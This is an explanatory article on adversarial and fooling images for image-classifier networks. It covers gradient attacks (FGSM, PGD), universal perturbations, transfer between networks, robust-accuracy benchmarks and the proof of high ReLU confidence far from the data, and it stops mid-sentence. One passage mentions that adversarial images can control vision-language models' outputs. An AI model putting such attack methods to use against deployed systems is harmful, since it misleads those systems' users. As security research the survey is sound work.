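# Adversarial examples and off-distribution inputs in discriminatively trained image networks: why they exist and what they mean for interpreting a network

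## What training a classifier fixes and what it leaves open

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "fire engine", to a picture. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that engineers set by training the network on labelled photographs. A network that labels new photographs very accurately can still respond oddly to other images. An adversarial example is an image with a small computed perturbation that changes the network's label but not the label people would give. A fooling image is unrecognisable to people, but a network assigns it to a class with high confidence. Researchers have known about such images for more than a decade and still disagree about why they exist. The question matters beyond security because several popular methods for finding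 out what a network has learned rely on its responses to synthetic or altered images.

Much of the disagreement concerns how far training determines a network's behaviour, and on which images.

### From pixels to probabilities

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels stores red, green and blue brightness values for each pixel, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Using these numbers as coordinates makes the photograph a point in a 3,072-dimensional space called pixel space. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has this format. Images from ImageNet, a much larger collection, typically enter a network as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Pixel space contains every possible picture, and nearly all of them look like television static. Each number can take 256 brightness levels, so there are $256^{3072}$, or about $10^{7,400}$, different images of CIFAR-10's size.

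For each image $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ scores, one per class. These are the logits, $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$q_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_y(x))}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k(x))}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $q_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the network's estimate of $p(y \mid x)$, the true probability of label $y$ given image $x$. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, or logit, which makes every value positive, then divides each value by the total so that they add up to one. Logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck give probabilities of roughly 94.6, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent. Logits of 105, 102 and 100 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. Since the probabilities must add up to one for any image, a network whose only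 classes are cat, dog and truck will divide its confidence among those three even when the input is static.

### The loss is an average over photographs

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is on a labelled image. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log q_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the picture in the example is a cat, the loss is about 0.06; if it is a dog, about 3.06. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal of ordinary training as making the average of this loss small over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that produces images and their labels. Spelled out as an integral over pixel space, the average is

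$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right] = \int p(x) \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\left[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x)\right] dx$$

The factor $p(x)$ at the front is the natural image distribution, the probability distribution of photographs of real scenes, and the training set is a sample from it. This factor weights the loss, so each region of pixel space contributes its total probability multiplied by the average loss inside it. A region where photographs almost never fall therefore contributes almost nothing, whatever the network does there.

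With realistic logits, a region of images with a minute probability adds almost nothing to the average cross-entropy loss, even though cross-entropy has no upper limit. The loss on an image is at most the gap between the highest logit and the correct class's logit, plus $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With a gap of 50 and 1,000 classes, that comes to about 57, so a region of total probability $10^{-100}$ would add less than $10^{-98}$ to the average. In practice, training averages the loss over a finite set of photographs (50,000 for CIFAR-10), so a region with no training image in it contributes exactly zero.

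The network's output on static is still not random, because the same weights that fit the photographs also compute the output for every other point in pixel space. The architecture, the starting weights and the optimisation procedure all influence which of the many good fits training arrives at. The loss doesn't measure the network's outputs at points outside the training photographs, and much of the later dispute is over what determines them.

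*High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (Dube, 2018) gives a reason to expect little from adding a "none of the above" class and training images for it. Images that belong to no class fill nearly all of pixel space, and the number of training images needed to surround the photographs on every side becomes impractically large as the resolution rises. Parts of this single-author preprint are doubtful, but the counting argument is hard to fault, though it leaves open how well a network might generalise from a modest sample of such images.

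### Discriminative and generative objectives

Training of this kind is discriminative: it fits a model of the label given the image, $p(y \mid x)$, with no term for how probable the image itself is. A generative classifier works in the other direction. It models how the images of each class are distributed, $p(x \mid y)$, and derives the label by Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{k} p(x \mid k)\, p(k)$$

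The probability of "cat" given a picture is the probability that a cat picture is exactly that one, times the proportion of pictures that are of cats, divided by the picture's total probability across all classes.

Dividing by $p(x)$ discards how probable the image itself is. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a strange pattern has probability $10^{-9000}$ among cat pictures and $10^{-9010}$ among dog pictures. Bayes' rule then gives "cat" with odds of ten billion to one, although the pattern looks nothing like either animal. So even a perfect $p(y \mid x)$ can assign a probability near 1 to a label when the image is absurd. A generative classifier also provides $p(x)$, which could be checked before accepting the label.

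Discriminative training does not fit a network to the density of images, $p(x)$. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) describes a way to get an estimate from the logits anyway, using $\log \sum_k \exp(z_k(x))$ as an estimate of $\log p(x)$ up to a constant. The algebra is sound, but the cross-entropy loss does not require the estimate to be accurate. Adding any function of the image, $c(x)$, to all $K$ logits leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged, but shifts the supposed $\log p(x)$ by $c(x)$. Where the estimate does track how natural an image is, that is a by-product of training.

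### What photographs have in common

Photographs occupy a particular part of pixel space. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values because most of a scene consists of surfaces that change slowly. The standard way to describe this is to split an image into waves of different spatial frequency $f$, with coarse variation at low $f$ and fine detail at high $f$, and measure the power in each. Field observed in the 1980s that power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, so doubling the frequency quarters the power, whereas static has equal power at every frequency. *Thermodynamics of natural images* (2008) connects the $1/f^2$ pattern with scale invariance, meaning that image statistics stay about the same when one zooms in or out.

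The spectrum's exponent varies somewhat from image to image and clusters around 2, according to Mumford's *Pattern theory*. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) gives 2.0 ± 0.1 for fifteen patches of one natural image. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) repeats an explanation from the 1990s, that scenes are collages of independent objects whose sizes themselves follow a power law. The spectrum is far from a full description of natural images, since, as Mumford points out, samples from the simplest random process with the right scaling look like clouds.

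A stronger claim is that natural images lie on or near an image manifold, an idealised surface in pixel space with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the surface's dimension, $m$, from the distances between images and their nearest neighbours. This works because doubling the radius around a point on such a surface multiplies the number of data points inside by about $2^m$. They obtained 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used. They also checked the method on synthetic dog pictures from an image generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near ten. This supports the estimator, but, as Pope and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot establish that real photographs form a manifold.

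More recent work suggests that a single number is too simple a description of the dimension of natural images. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to estimate $\log p(x)$ for grey ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, and derived a local dimension from how well the network can remove noise of a given strength from a given picture. Over a wide range of noise levels, the local dimension took almost every value from near zero to the full 4,096. Pictures of small objects on blank backgrounds had a low local dimension, while pictures full of dense texture had a nearly full one. This probably does not contradict Pope and colleagues outright, because they measured the large distances between different photographs, while Guth and colleagues looked at the immediate surroundings of single ones. But because the local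 dimension varies so much between pictures, "the image manifold" is best taken as shorthand.

### What "off-distribution" can mean

In high dimensions, every individual image has a very low probability, so a low probability alone does not make an image off-distribution. From the average of their estimated $\log p(x)$, Guth and colleagues put the number of natural images at about $10^{5,180}$, out of $10^{9,860}$ possible grey pictures of the same size. An ordinary photograph therefore has a probability of around one in $10^{5,180}$.

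A biased coin shows what to use instead. Let it land heads 90 per cent of the time and toss it 1,000 times. The single most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of about $10^{-46}$. Any particular sequence with 900 heads and 100 tails has a probability of about $10^{-141}$, which is 95 orders of magnitude lower. Yet nobody will ever see all heads, and more than 99 per cent of the time the number of tails will fall between 70 and 130. There is only one all-heads sequence, and there are around $10^{140}$ sequences with exactly 100 tails. Information theorists call the sequences that do turn up the typical set. A sequence $x_1, \dots, x_N$ belongs to it if

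$$\left| -\tfrac{1}{N} \log p(x_1, \dots, x_N) - H \right| \le \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average value of $-\log p$ for one toss, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. In words, a typical sequence is about as improbable, per toss, as the source makes sequences on average. Being too probable disqualifies it just as being too improbable does.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to images. Its example is a Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, centred on a uniformly grey picture, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction. The grey picture has the highest density, but samples lie in a thin shell about $\sigma\sqrt{3072} \approx 55\sigma$ away from it, and none of them looks grey. Trained models of images behave similarly. One trained on CIFAR-10's animals and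 vehicles gave higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to its own training data, but never generated a house number.

So "off-distribution" has to mean atypical, in the sense that sampling from the natural image distribution would practically never produce a picture of that kind. Static is the clear case. An exact test for a single image is harder to define. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that nobody had yet found one for general distributions, and measurements by Guth and colleagues suggest why. The coin's typical sequences all have nearly the same probability per toss, but the estimated probabilities of 50,000 test photographs differed by a factor of up to $10^{14,000}$. Static is at the low end of the scale and flat grey at the high end. There may be no agreed answer for borderline pictures, including photographs with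 a faint perturbation, and a later section covers this dispute.

### Perturbations, attacks and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$ with a small perturbation $\delta$, and "small" needs a measure. The two common ones are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance in pixel space, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. A common limit for small photographs is an L-infinity norm of 8/255, with brightness running from 0 to 1. In stored pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, that is eight steps, or about 3 per cent of the range, so a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph change by the full amount, the L2 norm is about 1.7; for the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture, it is about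 12. With 17 permitted values per number, the limit allows about $10^{3,780}$ different images around one CIFAR-10 photograph, and ordinary training uses only the original.

To find a harmful image among them, an attacker uses the same calculus that trains the network. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value (the gradient $\nabla_x L$), and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method:

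$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Each number moves up by $\epsilon$ if raising it would increase the loss, and down by $\epsilon$ if lowering it would, however large or small the effect. Anyone who thinks linearity and high dimension are enough to explain adversarial examples mainly has to explain why such a crude step succeeds so often. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), stress that the method is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation that works. They also give a targeted form, which subtracts the gradient of the loss for a chosen wrong label and so pushes the image towards that label.

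The iterated attack takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ moves any image outside the allowed region to the nearest point within it. For an L-infinity limit, this means clipping each number to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The attack is usually called projected gradient descent, or PGD, even though it increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which is a reasonable inference from that experiment but not a proof.

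Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues had averaged the loss on each photograph with the loss on its one-step perturbed copy. Mądry and colleagues replaced the photograph altogether with the worst image the attack could find:

$$\min_\theta \int p(x) \sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\left[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x + \delta)\right] dx$$

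Adversarial training chooses the weights that make the average loss small when every photograph has its most damaging allowed perturbation. Since the weights keep changing, the attack has to run again at every step. The objective now covers a small box around each photograph, but it still does not constrain the network's output on static, which lies far outside all the boxes.

Researchers call such a network a robust model and measure its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated perturbation size. This figure depends on the attack: the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scored 64 per cent against perturbations computed without access to its gradients and 46 per cent against attacks that used them. A better attack can only lower the figure, so a published robust accuracy is an upper limit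 on the true one.

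## The evidence that networks respond strongly to unnatural images

Any explanation of adversarial and fooling images has to account for three observations: small perturbations can change the label a network gives an image, networks confidently label images that people can't recognise, and both kinds of image often have the same effect on networks that weren't used to make them. The early experiments, from 2013 to 2016, used networks that are now obsolete, so their exact percentages are mainly of historical interest, but later networks show the same effects.

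### Small perturbations change the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example". For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ of their choosing, they looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that would make the network answer $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's label for the image, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps each value in the valid range, 0 to 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. The paper therefore uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label $l$. The weighting is chosen by a search for the smallest perturbation that still makes the network output $l$. The true minimum may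 be smaller than the perturbation found this way.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reports finding an adversarial example for every image tried, on every network. The networks included several small classifiers of handwritten digits, AlexNet (a well-known ImageNet network from 2012) and a car detector on top of a network with about a billion weights. For AlexNet, the root mean square change in pixel values averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. AlexNet classified all the altered photographs shown in the paper, which were chosen at random, as "ostrich".

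The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images, with 60,000 for training. Larger perturbations were needed to cause misclassification, from 0.058 to 0.14 depending on the classifier. For the three networks that misclassified fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary test digits, the figure was between 0.058 and 0.086. The most resistant classifier, at 0.14, was a linear one with a very heavy penalty on large weights, and it misclassified 20 per cent of ordinary digits.

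Random noise does much less damage than a computed perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images of digits, with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. The digits became barely legible, but a network classified 51 per cent of them correctly. Computed perturbations about one sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Any explanation must account for why a few directions in pixel space matter so much more than a typical one.

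Networks can also give wrong answers with high confidence. Using the one-step fast gradient sign method with $\epsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues made a maxout network mislabel 89.4 per cent of the MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in the wrong labels. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, a CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 87.15 per cent of its test images, with an average probability of 96.6 per cent on the wrong labels. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, so the MNIST figures are not evidence about invisible perturbations, but people can still read the digits easily.

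All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether one fixed perturbation could change the network's label for most photographs. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation $v$ of zero and goes through a set of training images. If adding $v$ doesn't change an image's label, it computes the smallest extra change that would, adds that to $v$, and moves $v$ back to the nearest perturbation within the size limit. The algorithm repeats the pass until $v$ changes enough labels.

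A single perturbation, computed from 10,000 training images and limited to 10 brightness steps out of 255, changed the labels of between 77.8 and 93.7 per cent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. These figures can include images that the network had already misclassified. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from 2014, a perturbation computed from only 500 images still changed more than 30 per cent of labels on new photographs, even though at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no image in that set.

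There is also more than one such perturbation for each network. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images and ran the algorithm again, they got perturbations nearly at right angles to the earlier ones. The networks mostly assigned the perturbed photographs to a few "dominant" labels, which nobody had chosen in advance. Retraining helped only a little. After the researchers trained the network with the 93.7 per cent rate further on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, a new perturbation computed against it still changed 76.2 per cent of labels.

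### Unrecognisable images receive confident labels

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for any image that a network would label confidently, without starting from a photograph and staying close to it, as an adversarial example does. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm that kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. The algorithm repeatedly changed one of these images at random and kept the new version for any class on which the network scored it higher than the current best. A single run could therefore produce images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

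The results depended heavily on how the algorithm stored an image. In the direct encoding, each pixel value was a separate number that could mutate independently, and the search began from random static. The indirect encoding used a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small formula-like network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Because one change to the CPPN alters the whole picture, CPPN images tend to have symmetry, stripes and repeated motifs. Users of PicBreeder, a website where people bred CPPN images by picking the ones they liked, had also produced pictures of things that both people and AlexNet could recognise.

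On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99 per cent within 200 generations, with images that looked nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the direct encoding had a median confidence of only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image of static at 99 per cent or more. CPPN images reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3 per cent on all of ImageNet's validation photographs and 86.7 per cent on those it labelled correctly. The comparison is not entirely even, because evolution kept the highest-scoring image for each class, while the photographs were not chosen for their scores. It still shows that high confidence did not mean an image was natural.

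Many of the CPPN images contained some feature of their class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some copies of a repeated motif, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. They took this as a sign that the network relied more on parts and textures than on an object's overall arrangement. A third method, gradient ascent, starts from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one class's probability. It reached 99.99 per cent confidence with images that looked different from those of the other two methods and were mostly unrecognisable.

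Training MNIST networks to recognise fooling images did not stop new ones from fooling them. Nguyen and colleagues added an extra class for fooling images, trained a new network with it, evolved new fooling images against that network, and added those to the class. They repeated this up to a fifteenth network, by which point fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. Median confidence in newly evolved images fell to 72.52 per cent for the fourth network but was back at 99.15 per cent for the fifteenth.

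On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images in the fooling class, so it had apparently learned what CPPN images look like, whether or not they depict anything. Dube's counting argument against a "none of the above" class concerns all of pixel space, of which CPPN images are a small and stylistically uniform part.

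Goodfellow and colleagues thought the evolutionary search was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, because plain noise also drew confident predictions. They drew 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, fed them to classifiers trained on MNIST, and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 0.5. They called such inputs "rubbish class" examples.

| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
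|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output (MNIST) | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate yes/no output per class (MNIST) | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear softmax classifier (MNIST) | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network (MNIST) | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network (CIFAR-10, 1,000 samples) | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The network in the second row has separate yes/no outputs, which, unlike those of a softmax, can all stay near zero. It still confidently labelled more than two thirds of the noise samples as digits. The RBF network, whose scores fall with distance from learned templates, did this for none of them. A one-step attack made it mislabel 55.4 per cent of digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2 per cent. A classifier can therefore be vulnerable to small perturbations without being confident about noise.

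These rates may not hold for other kinds of noise or other networks. If the MNIST pixels ran from 0 to 1, as in the one-step attacks, about two thirds of the values in each noise sample lay outside that range, and the samples were further from any digit than displayable static would be. The evolved images also suggest that a network trained on ImageNet is harder to fool with static. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 network's errors on noise were "frog", and none were "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck".

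After a single gradient step towards a chosen class, the noise received that label 75.3 per cent of the time on average, with a low of 24.7 per cent for airplanes. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise without reducing its accuracy on real images, but one gradient step applied to the noise could still fool it.

### The same images work on separately trained networks

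A perturbation computed against one network might work only because of accidents in that network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by training two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST's training set, 30,000 digits each. They then perturbed test digits to fool the first network and ran the second network on them.

At the smallest size that fooled the first network, about 0.06, the perturbations made the second network misread 5.9 per cent of the digits, against 2.4 per cent with random noise of that size. Enlarging the perturbations to 0.1 raised the second network's error to 43 per cent, against 2.7 per cent with noise. The first network misread 27 per cent of the enlarged examples made for the second. A network with a different number of units, trained on the same half of the data as the first, misread 98 per cent of the enlarged examples made for the first.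 The weak transfer at the smallest size is unsurprising, because a minimal perturbation only just crosses the first network's boundary between two classes. If the second network's boundary lies even slightly further out, that network still classifies the digit correctly.

Different networks also often give the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with a deep maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for the maxout and RBF networks. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, two classifiers would match about 11 per cent of the time. Errors are rarely that even, so the fair baseline is higher, but probably far below 84.6 per cent.

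Averaging several networks doesn't remove the effect either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and combined their outputs. The combined networks had an error rate of 91.1 per cent on images perturbed to fool all twelve, and 87.9 per cent on images perturbed to fool just one.

Universal perturbations give the clearest figures for ImageNet, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried each network's perturbation on five others:

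| Network used to compute the perturbation | Labels changed on that network | Labels changed on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

Even in the pairing where transfer was weakest, a perturbation computed on one network changed 39.2 per cent of the other's labels. Perturbations transferred best between networks with similar designs. For example, VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in depth, and a perturbation computed on either changed about 73 per cent of labels on the other.

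Fooling images transfer less completely. Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against one copy of AlexNet and tested them on a second copy that differed only in its random starting weights. The second copy chose the same label for 64.4 per cent of them, averaged over both directions, but both copies had 99 per cent confidence in the shared label for only 6.1 per cent. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the label carried over for about a fifth of the images, which is still a lot with 1,000 possible labels. The search therefore found some responses specific to one network and some shared by networks trained on the same photographs.

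Nguyen and colleagues also searched directly for images that fool several networks. They evolved images to raise the average confidence of three ImageNet networks, and obtained fooling images with confidence of 90 per cent or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training still provides no protection against computed perturbations. Researchers usually compare networks' robustness on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, chose AutoAttack because when researchers reran published evaluations with it, they found that almost all had overestimated robustness.

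On the leaderboard in late 2020, a network with ordinary training correctly labelled 94.78 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images but 0.00 per cent of images attacked at the common limit of 8/255. On the attacked images, four published defences scored below 2 per cent, a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04 per cent, and the best entry scored 65.87 per cent.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more computing power would close the gap. They adversarially trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

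$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large they get.

Guided by the fit, they trained a network that reached 73.71 per cent robust accuracy and 93.68 per cent clean accuracy, about three points better than the previous record for robustness. The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, even with perfectly realistic synthetic images. They estimated that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the day. Their largest run used a little over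 $10^{21}$, so the estimate extrapolates the curve over almost nine orders of magnitude, and a better training method could change it.

To investigate the ceiling, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had got wrong. Assuming people would label all the others correctly, average human accuracy was 90.46 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of these images as invalid because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted. Excluding them raises the network's score to 79.49 per cent. Three team members are a very small sample, but it seems safe to conclude that 100 per cent is the wrong target for this benchmark.

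The record has moved by less than two points since early 2024 on either of two recent rankings. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed 98 CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench and reports a top score of 75.28 per cent for MeanSparse, a network with 93.6 per cent clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, so the order at the top is uncertain. None of the entries that Bunzel reviewed is newer than 2024, which could mean that the methods have stalled or researchers have moved on to other problems.

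Robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet, even with a stricter limit on the attack. Bunzel found that 30 models averaged 46.69 per cent robust accuracy when the attack could change each pixel value by at most 4/255. The same models averaged 73.12 per cent on clean images, 8.5 points below the same architectures with ordinary training. Robust models for either kind of image are therefore less accurate on clean photographs and still misclassify a large share of attacked ones.

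There is less evidence on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. Bartoldson and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 2,629 attacked images, and it labelled 44.12 per cent correctly, against about 64 per cent for the three people. The attack had targeted a different network, so this may be another case of transfer. But GPT-4 did not label the clean versions, so some of its errors may be due to the low resolution of the images, which were 32 by 32 pixels. An attack computed against the model itself would be a harder test, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bailey and colleagues which reports that adversarial images can control what such models produce. The vision-language models of 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4 was, but they are probably still vulnerable, because no known training method has removed the effect even from classifiers of tiny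 photographs. Results from 2023 and 2024 cannot establish how vulnerable they are.

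## The view that training leaves unnatural images unconstrained

One explanation of fooling images is that training does not specifically constrain how a network classifies them. The cross-entropy loss gives static and CPPN patterns almost no weight, so the network's confident classifications of them are by-products of fitting photographs and weak evidence of what it has learned.

A lack of constraint doesn't explain much by itself, because an unconstrained network could just as easily assign low confidence to every unfamiliar image. Anyone who holds this view must also explain why confidence is high on images far from natural photographs, and why small changes to those photographs so readily change the label.

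### The volume argument

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their evolutionary search would produce recognisable pictures. When it didn't, they hypothesised that a class's region may be far larger than the part its photographs occupy, because a discriminative model divides all of pixel space among its classes. A search that rewards only confidence can then end up anywhere in that region, most of which is far from any photograph.

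Guth and colleagues estimate that there are $10^{5,180}$ natural images among the $10^{9,860}$ possible grey pictures. A classifier with 1,000 classes gives every possible picture a top label, so the average class gets about $10^{9,857}$ of them. That is $10^{4,677}$ times the number of natural images in all classes combined.

This explains why most pictures that a network would label "starfish" look nothing like a starfish, but not why the network assigns them high confidence. To explain the confidence, Nguyen and colleagues also assumed that a picture far from the boundaries of its region gets a high probability. This holds if the scores keep growing with distance from the boundary, but they don't in every classifier.

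One pattern in Nguyen and colleagues' results fits the volume argument. ImageNet has many more classes of dogs and cats than of cars, and the network gave unusually low confidence to images evolved to be classified as dogs or cats. This is possibly because similar breeds share the same part of pixel space, so an image has to score high for one breed and low for all the similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues also suggested that the network had seen more dogs and cats and was less overfitted to them. Their experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.

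### Confidence far from the data

One common family of networks uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that if all the pixel values of almost any image $x$ are multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, a ReLU network's probability for some class approaches 1.

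The proof has three steps:

1. Each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies and adds. Pixel space therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each one the logits are a linear function of the image plus a constant, $z(x) = Vx + a$.
2. The images $\alpha x$ form a straight line running outwards from the all-black image. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
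3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. If class $k$ has the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$, its probability is

$$q_\theta(k \mid \alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} \exp\left(\alpha\,(v_l - v_k)\cdot x + a_l - a_k\right)}$$

Every $(v_l - v_k)\cdot x$ is negative, so each exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the probability tends to 1. With ten classes, if the largest logit is 9.1 above the other nine and those nine are equal, the probability is 99.9 per cent. The theorem requires only that no two rows of $V$ are identical, a condition that ordinary training is very unlikely to violate.

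Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues point out. They therefore tested the idea by multiplying static by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9 per cent. The median factor needed was 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. When they clipped the scaled pictures back to the valid range, the CIFAR-10 network still gave 99.9 per cent of them a confidence above 95 per cent. A factor of 8.1 pushes about 88 per cent of the values in uniform static past the upper limit, so a typical clipped picture is mostly white with coloured specks. The experiment shows that a network can assign high confidence to meaningless images within the valid range, but the theorem doesn't explain why this happens.

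The theorem also depends on the architecture. It covers fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks, but not most vision transformers, which rescale their internal values for each input. Hein and colleagues proved the opposite for RBF networks, whose scores are sums of terms like $\exp(-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2)$ centred on the training images $x_l$. For an input far from all the training images, these terms approach zero, the scores become nearly equal, and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that an RBF network was not confident about any of their noise samples. So the training photographs don't determine how a network responds to static, and its architecture strongly influences that response.

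If the ordinary loss really leaves this open, then adding a term for noise should change the network's behaviour on noise at little cost to its accuracy on photographs. Hein and colleagues trained networks on

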